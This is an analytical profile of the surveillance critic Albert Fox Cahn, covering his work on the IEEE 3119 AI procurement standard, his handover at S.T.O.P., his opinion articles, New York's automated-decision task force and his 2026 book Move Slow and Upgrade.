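Cahn's biographies also list him as a member of the working group for IEEE P3119, a standard for how governments buy AI. The "P" marks a project still in progress. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that writes technical standards, approved the project on 23 September 2021, and the group first met that October. Gisele Waters, who chaired the group, wrote in IEEE SA's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that the usual ways of buying government technology were "no longer fit for purpose". The project started with 48 interested people from 12 countries.

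The group set out to agree on common definitions and to describe the purchase of an AI system as a series of steps. According to IEEE SA, an agency first defines the problem it wants to solve, then plans the purchase and invites bids. Next it evaluates the products, including how they would affect the public, and then it carries out the contract. The plan also covered systems governments build for themselves.

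IEEE (2025) published the standard on 23 May 2025 as IEEE 3119-2025, a 177-page document that one standards shop sells for $172. NASPO Pulse's *AI for Government*, a podcast for state purchasing officials, calls it the first standard dedicated to buying AI and automated decision systems. Like other IEEE standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The subject suits Cahn, who had spent years fighting a police department that hid its technology purchases from the public. It is unclear how much he contributed, and Waters's article does not mention him. She invited anyone to join for free, so membership was not an IEEE honour. His 2026 biographies still say that he "serves" on the working group and use the project's old number.

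Cahn also sits on the New York Immigration Coalition's Immigrant Leaders Council and was a founding member of the advisory council of the New York Immigrant Freedom Fund. He is on the editorial board of Anthem Ethics of Personal Data Collection.

### The handover at S.T.O.P.

In a 2025 letter to supporters, *A New Chapter For S.T.O.P. & Me*, Cahn announced that he would step down as executive director later that year. He wrote that he had founded S.T.O.P. hoping "to do a bit of good for a year or two", with no idea what it would become. He thought it would need "a different type of leadership, and a different leader" to keep growing, but did not say what the new leader should do differently. The search for a successor had already begun, and S.T.O.P. was in better financial shape than at the end of 2023.

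As founder in residence, he would keep only a small role, though he promised to help his successor get started. The University of Cambridge had offered him the chance to research and teach about AI and human rights from that autumn.

Michelle Dahl introduced herself as executive director on 20 October 2025, in *Introducing our new Executive Director!*. Like Cahn, she is a civil rights lawyer. She came from a fellowship at the National Police Accountability Project, where she had prepared national resources for lawsuits over police misconduct. Before law school she worked for several years in community engagement and non-profit development, which usually means fundraising. That experience was useful to S.T.O.P., whose donations in 2024 had fallen well short of its costs. One of her first plans was a Litigation Advisory Council of experienced lawyers from leading firms, which would extend S.T.O.P.'s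 existing practice of sharing cases with outside firms.

Dahl wrote that Cahn would "continue actively collaborating" with the staff as founder in residence and a board member, which was more than his own letter had promised. Cahn gave up the daily running of S.T.O.P. but kept a say in how his successor runs it, since a non-profit's board normally appoints and supervises its executive director.

### The year at Cambridge

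Cahn's main post at Cambridge is at the Centre of Governance and Human Rights, which first called him a practitioner in residence and later a visiting scholar practitioner. He is also a visiting scholar at Pembroke College. Unlike his American fellowships, the Cambridge post came as he was giving up full-time work at S.T.O.P. He told supporters he would spend part of the year deciding "what direction my own work can next take to have the greatest impact".

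His main publication from this period is his first book, *Move Slow and Upgrade* (Cambridge University Press, 2026). He also kept writing about New York, and in January 2026 he published an article urging the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, not to continue the drone programme of his predecessor, Eric Adams. Cambridge's biography of him does not describe any courses he taught or research projects he carried out there.

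Cahn's year at Cambridge began in autumn 2025 and should have ended by autumn 2026. Both 2026 biographies still list his Cambridge posts as current and list no new job, so he may have extended his stay, or the biographies may be out of date.

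## Opinion articles, the 2026 book and views on AI

Cahn wrote for newspapers and magazines throughout his years at S.T.O.P., usually to back a bill, attack a police purchase or warn people against a new product. His biography credits him with more than 100 articles. On the same page, S.T.O.P. lists about 220 "S.T.O.P. Op-Eds" without bylines, beginning with a January 2019 Slate piece on the NYPD's drones. Colleagues wrote some of them.

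At least two of the articles on AI are not his. In NBC's *The killer robots are coming. Here's our best shot at stopping them*, from July 2019, the writer describes quitting a job as head of data operations at Clarifai, an AI start-up. That fits Liz O'Sullivan, who left Clarifai that year in a public protest over autonomous weapons and was S.T.O.P.'s first technology director, according to The Markup. She and Dickerson also wrote TechCrunch's *Here are a few ways GPT-3 can go wrong* (2020), which is on the list too. Cahn's own figure is still believable, since it requires him to have written fewer than half of the entries.

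### Where the articles appear

Most articles about city and state policy appeared in New York outlets. Gotham Gazette, a site about city politics, ran about two dozen, many under the running title "Surveillance and the City", and the Daily News ran nearly as many. Others appeared in City Limits and Albany's Times Union. These articles tend to name an official or a contract. One from April 2021 accused the Council speaker, Corey Johnson, of "bottling up" a ban on facial recognition, and one from that December called on the city to cancel its contract for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire.

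National outlets published Cahn's broader arguments. Fast Company, The Daily Beast and Wired account for about 60 entries on the list, on subjects such as Apple's AirTags, police access to abortion-related data and the FBI's use of foreign intelligence databases. The last Wired and Daily Beast articles listed date from 2023. After that, his longer national pieces appeared mainly in The Atlantic, Business Insider and Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy. Some of the Business Insider articles have little to do with surveillance, including one on homeowners' insurance and another on the business of running.

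### New York's task force on automated decisions

Cahn's most detailed article on AI regulation, *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*, describes what went wrong with a New York City task force whose meetings he attended. A 2017 law created the task force to study the automated systems that city agencies use to make decisions, in areas from predictive policing to school assignments. It was a compromise, as the Council's original proposal would have let the city use only open-source systems. Cahn attended on behalf of his boss at CAIR-NY and was, in his words, "an appointee in all but title". Fast Company published the article in November 2019, a week after the task force released its report.

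The members could not agree on what an automated decision system was. City officials warned that a broad definition would cover every calculator and Excel file, and an employee might need permission from several agencies to build a pivot table. They wanted to cover only algorithms and advanced machine learning. Cahn thought this would miss much of the danger, because some of the most powerful automated systems run on spreadsheets or simple scripts. He wrote that one Michigan system had wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

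Cahn did not offer his own definition in the article, but his criticism suggests one based on what a system decides about people and whether a human checks the decision, rather than on how sophisticated the software is. Regulators using that definition would exclude calculators but still cover crude programs that cause harm.

The task force's members wanted to see how the city's systems performed in practice, but according to Cahn the city delayed and then refused. He wrote that the city already had model cards for dozens of systems. These short documents give a model's intended use, training data and measured performance. The task force's final report ran to 36 pages. Eight pages contained recommendations, and more than half the report covered the group's history, the members' CVs and thanks to witnesses.

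Cahn was not a neutral witness. He had also stopped attending task force meetings in January 2019, when he left CAIR-NY, so he must have learned of that spring's refusals from others. He stayed in touch with members and testified at a Council hearing on the task force that April. He does not say how he knew about the model cards. The report's length is easier to check, and eight pages of recommendations is not much for 18 months' work.

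The later articles on S.T.O.P.'s list oppose weak regulation of AI. A Fast Company headline from April 2021 rejected "weak laws governing AI in hiring" and called for a ban. That November, an article in Gotham Gazette urged the mayor to veto a Council bill, arguing that it would make AI bias worse. S.T.O.P. had itself campaigned for a weak disclosure law, the POST Act. The two positions are compatible if a disclosure law makes a later ban easier, but a weak rule on hiring software could give employers an official justification for continuing to use it.

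### GPT-3, vaccine passes and anonymity

In September 2020 The Guardian published an article by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and asked in the headline whether humans were scared yet. Cahn replied in the same newspaper a few days later with *A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3*. He called the model "quite impressive" but denied that it was an author.

Cahn argued that an author is whoever chooses the argument, perspective, goal and format, and that people had made those choices for GPT-3. They had told it to write about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and had told it what humans thought and feared. The model produced eight versions, and editors threw away nearly 90 per cent of the text and edited the rest. Cahn put GPT-3 in the same category as the spelling checkers that software firms were advertising in 1981, and wrote that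 calling it the author was like calling a car on cruise control self-driving. Laura Smith reported in California Magazine that people who understood language software had made similar objections.

The argument was convincing about that article, but it depends on how much people still have to do. An editor who picks the best parts of eight drafts is writing, but someone who publishes the first result of a one-line instruction has made far fewer of the choices Cahn listed and, by his own test, has a weaker claim to be the author.

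Cahn also wrote that machines "have no volition" and that the danger to writers' jobs was "largely a phantom … at least for now". A program can do harm without a will of its own, and S.T.O.P.'s list includes two later articles on such harms, "Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots" and "An Autistic Teenager Fell Hard for a Chatbot", both published in The Atlantic in 2024.

During the pandemic, Cahn often criticized digital vaccine passes. His articles include "I Forged New York's Digital Vaccine Passport in 11 Minutes Flat", published in the Daily Beast in April 2021. Two weeks later, a Wired headline described vaccine registries as good and vaccine apps as invasive. Registries are records that health authorities already kept, and Cahn later based a book on the same preference for improving an existing system over launching a new app.

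The articles on facial recognition also changed over the years. A Daily News headline in April 2019 said the technology was not "close to ready for prime-time", and another in 2021 called it "too prone to errors". That objection weakens as the software improves. The Atlantic's *The Facial-Recognition Sham* (2025), also on S.T.O.P.'s list, raises a problem that more accurate software would make worse. It warns that without anonymous access to the internet, companies and government agencies could track people more closely than ever, and compares the result to China's centralised tracking systems.

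### *Move Slow and Upgrade*

Cahn's first book, *Move Slow and Upgrade*, came out on 5 February 2026. He wrote it with Evan Selinger, a philosopher of technology at Rochester Institute of Technology who had already written several opinion articles with him. The title inverts Mark Zuckerberg's motto "move fast and break things". In the book, which is meant for general readers, Selinger and Cahn (2026) want to replace the hunt for breakthroughs with "upgrades", gradual changes backed by good evidence when people invest in them.

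They use "innovation" to mean change that is both disruptive (it fractures the status quo) and discontinuous (it happens all at once). In their sense, releasing a new species into a lake and hoping that it eats the pollution is an innovation, while decades of environmental rules that slowly clean the lake are an upgrade. The book opens with car makers who replaced simple knobs with touchscreens, so that a driver with a fogged windscreen has to look away from the road. It then discusses the Titan submersible, whose builder ignored warnings before it imploded in 2023 and killed five people (the book gives the number as four).

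Selinger and Cahn argue that innovators plan for the best case, while upgraders plan for the median case, roughly the result they would expect with ordinary luck. They compare an innovation to spending a dollar on a lottery ticket and an upgrade to putting the dollar in the bank.

The median outcome is a sensible guide for a school district or city buying a system, but a poor one for deciding what research a whole society should fund. A project that has one chance in twenty of returning fifty times its cost, and otherwise loses everything, has a median return of zero but an average return of two and a half times the stake. A venture capitalist who can afford many such bets should take them, but someone who looked only at the median would turn down every one. A school district or city usually buys one system at a time, and its pupils or residents live with the result if the bet fails. Selinger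 and Cahn make a related point when they complain that investors leave others to deal with the social harm their products cause.

It also gives little information about rare disasters. The authors' favourite field is cybersecurity, where people plan for the worst case, and their chapter on it is called "The Land of the True Upgraders". Cahn explains why in Hendrix's *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism* (2026), an interview with both authors for Tech Policy Press. One outdated program or untrained employee can let an attacker in, so security teams build in backups and try to contain the damage. So in practice an upgrader prepares for serious harm while expecting modest benefits.

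### Ring and the Covid apps

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera brand, is the case closest to Cahn's work at S.T.O.P. Selinger and Cahn say that the company convinced millions of Americans that surveillance would keep them safe, without credible evidence that its cameras worked. They recommend better locks and secure places for parcel deliveries. In the interview, Cahn also suggested window bars and lights on timers, and said that buyers can easily understand what such things do and how they fail.

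He also described harms from Ring cameras that a lock cannot cause. Police can use the footage to track people, and Ring's Neighbors app sends so many alerts that its users become more afraid of where they live. Selinger thought this was foreseeable because Ring had combined a camera with a social network and encouraged people to report anything suspicious.

Ring promises safety, so it should be able to show that its cameras provide it. If it cannot, that is a good reason not to buy one, though it does not prove that cameras never prevent crime. Cahn called the alternatives "evidence-based" but named no studies in the interview. The privacy objection is the better argument because it would hold even if the cameras worked.

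The chapter on Covid-19 covers contact-tracing apps, thermal cameras and digital vaccine passports. Selinger and Cahn consider these products unreliable and therefore dangerous in a pandemic. Another chapter describes remote proctoring, software that watches students through their own computers during exams. Schools adopted it in an emergency, and some kept it afterwards. Two other chapters cover the metaverse (Zuckerberg's virtual world) and cryptocurrency. Selinger and Cahn describe Bitcoin as a slow and expensive way to pay, with no way to correct mistakes.

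### Does the book defend a broken status quo?

Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, put it to the authors that a book in praise of slow change could sound like a defence of existing institutions. He said that many voters on the left and right think those institutions have failed and see technology as a way to shake them up.

Cahn called this a "false binary". He said people do not have to choose between a broken system and an "unhinged lottery ticket scheme", because small improvements have more often solved important problems, though they get less attention because they make a boring story. Selinger added that the authors do not oppose all ambitious projects but think society has greatly overvalued them.

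The hardest case for their argument is the mRNA vaccine, which moved from design to mass use within about a year. Cahn replied that researchers had spent decades improving the underlying technology. He conceded that the final push was "a bit of a moonshot", but said governments had departed from the normal rules to meet a catastrophe, whereas Silicon Valley tends to build first and look for a justification later. In the book, he and Selinger call the vaccines a remarkable breakthrough but argue that upgrades to existing systems would have helped too.

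The better way to distinguish the vaccine from the products they dislike is by its justification. Large language models also followed decades of patient work, and Cahn himself described GPT-3 in 2020 as "the product of decades of advancement in machine learning". But the vaccine makers had a definite problem to solve, and they ran large trials before millions of people took the product. A rule requiring both is useful, but it is about evidence and has little to do with the "slow" in the title. It would allow a fast, disruptive change that met both requirements.

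Early praise for the book came largely from sympathisers. Hendrix wrote its foreword, and the publisher's page has endorsements from nine writers and academics, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and the law professor Frank Pasquale. Mark Hurst, who had interviewed the authors on his radio show, recommended the book in Creative Good's *In praise of moving slow*, an April 2026 newsletter. He liked its complaint that innovators tell people what they need without asking them, which is also the thesis of a book he wrote. None of this is an independent review, and none of it tests the case studies. At the Cambridge launch, Cahn said that the public had paid for high-risk innovations, according to the Centre of Governance and Human Rights' *Albert Fox Cahn launches new book*, which misnames the book *Move Slow and Update*.

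### Claims about AI in 2026

Selinger and Cahn are more moderate in the chapter on generative AI than elsewhere. They describe tools like ChatGPT as "sophisticated pattern-matching systems" that imitate intelligence without understanding. They warn against some uses, with political campaigns as the main example, and welcome others, such as helping doctors write more empathetic messages to patients. They complain more generally that the industry worked backwards, since few people would have told a pollster that the time it takes to write things was one of society's most pressing problems.

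Cahn was more dismissive in the March 2026 interview. He grouped AI with the metaverse and cryptocurrency, called it a bubble "constantly on the brink of bursting" and thought the fear of missing out was fading as people saw "just how short these apps are coming up". He said product managers at the largest technology companies had told him they could not find profitable uses for models that had cost billions. He also said that running a model that could replace manual work often cost more than paying people the minimum wage to do it.

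Results published since the interview weaken the comparison with the metaverse. In October 2025, five months before the interview, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent, which fits Cahn's description. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even Fable 5.2 fell short on most projects, so Cahn was right that AI cannot solve many of the problems people give it. But a model that matches professionals on about two in five of these projects can do work that clients pay for, and by Anthropic's figures the shortfall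 that he expected to disillusion buyers has shrunk considerably in a year. The index does not measure running costs, and Cahn's only evidence on those came from unnamed managers talking about the models of early 2026 or before.

His practical advice applies whether or not AI fails. He wants governments to prepare for the next wave of hype through politics and procurement rules, which are also the subject of the IEEE standard he worked on. An agency that has to name its problem and see evidence before it buys will be better protected from useless products and will have to think harder about powerful ones. Selinger objected that AI job interviews signal to applicants that the company does not care enough to talk to them, a problem better software would not fix. He also thinks chatbots should not give advice at all, a position Cahn did not explicitly adopt.

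Neither the interview nor the book's introduction discusses autonomous weapons, loss of human control over AI systems or the risk of a catastrophe. The killer robots article on S.T.O.P.'s list calls for an international ban, but it expresses its author's views, not Cahn's.
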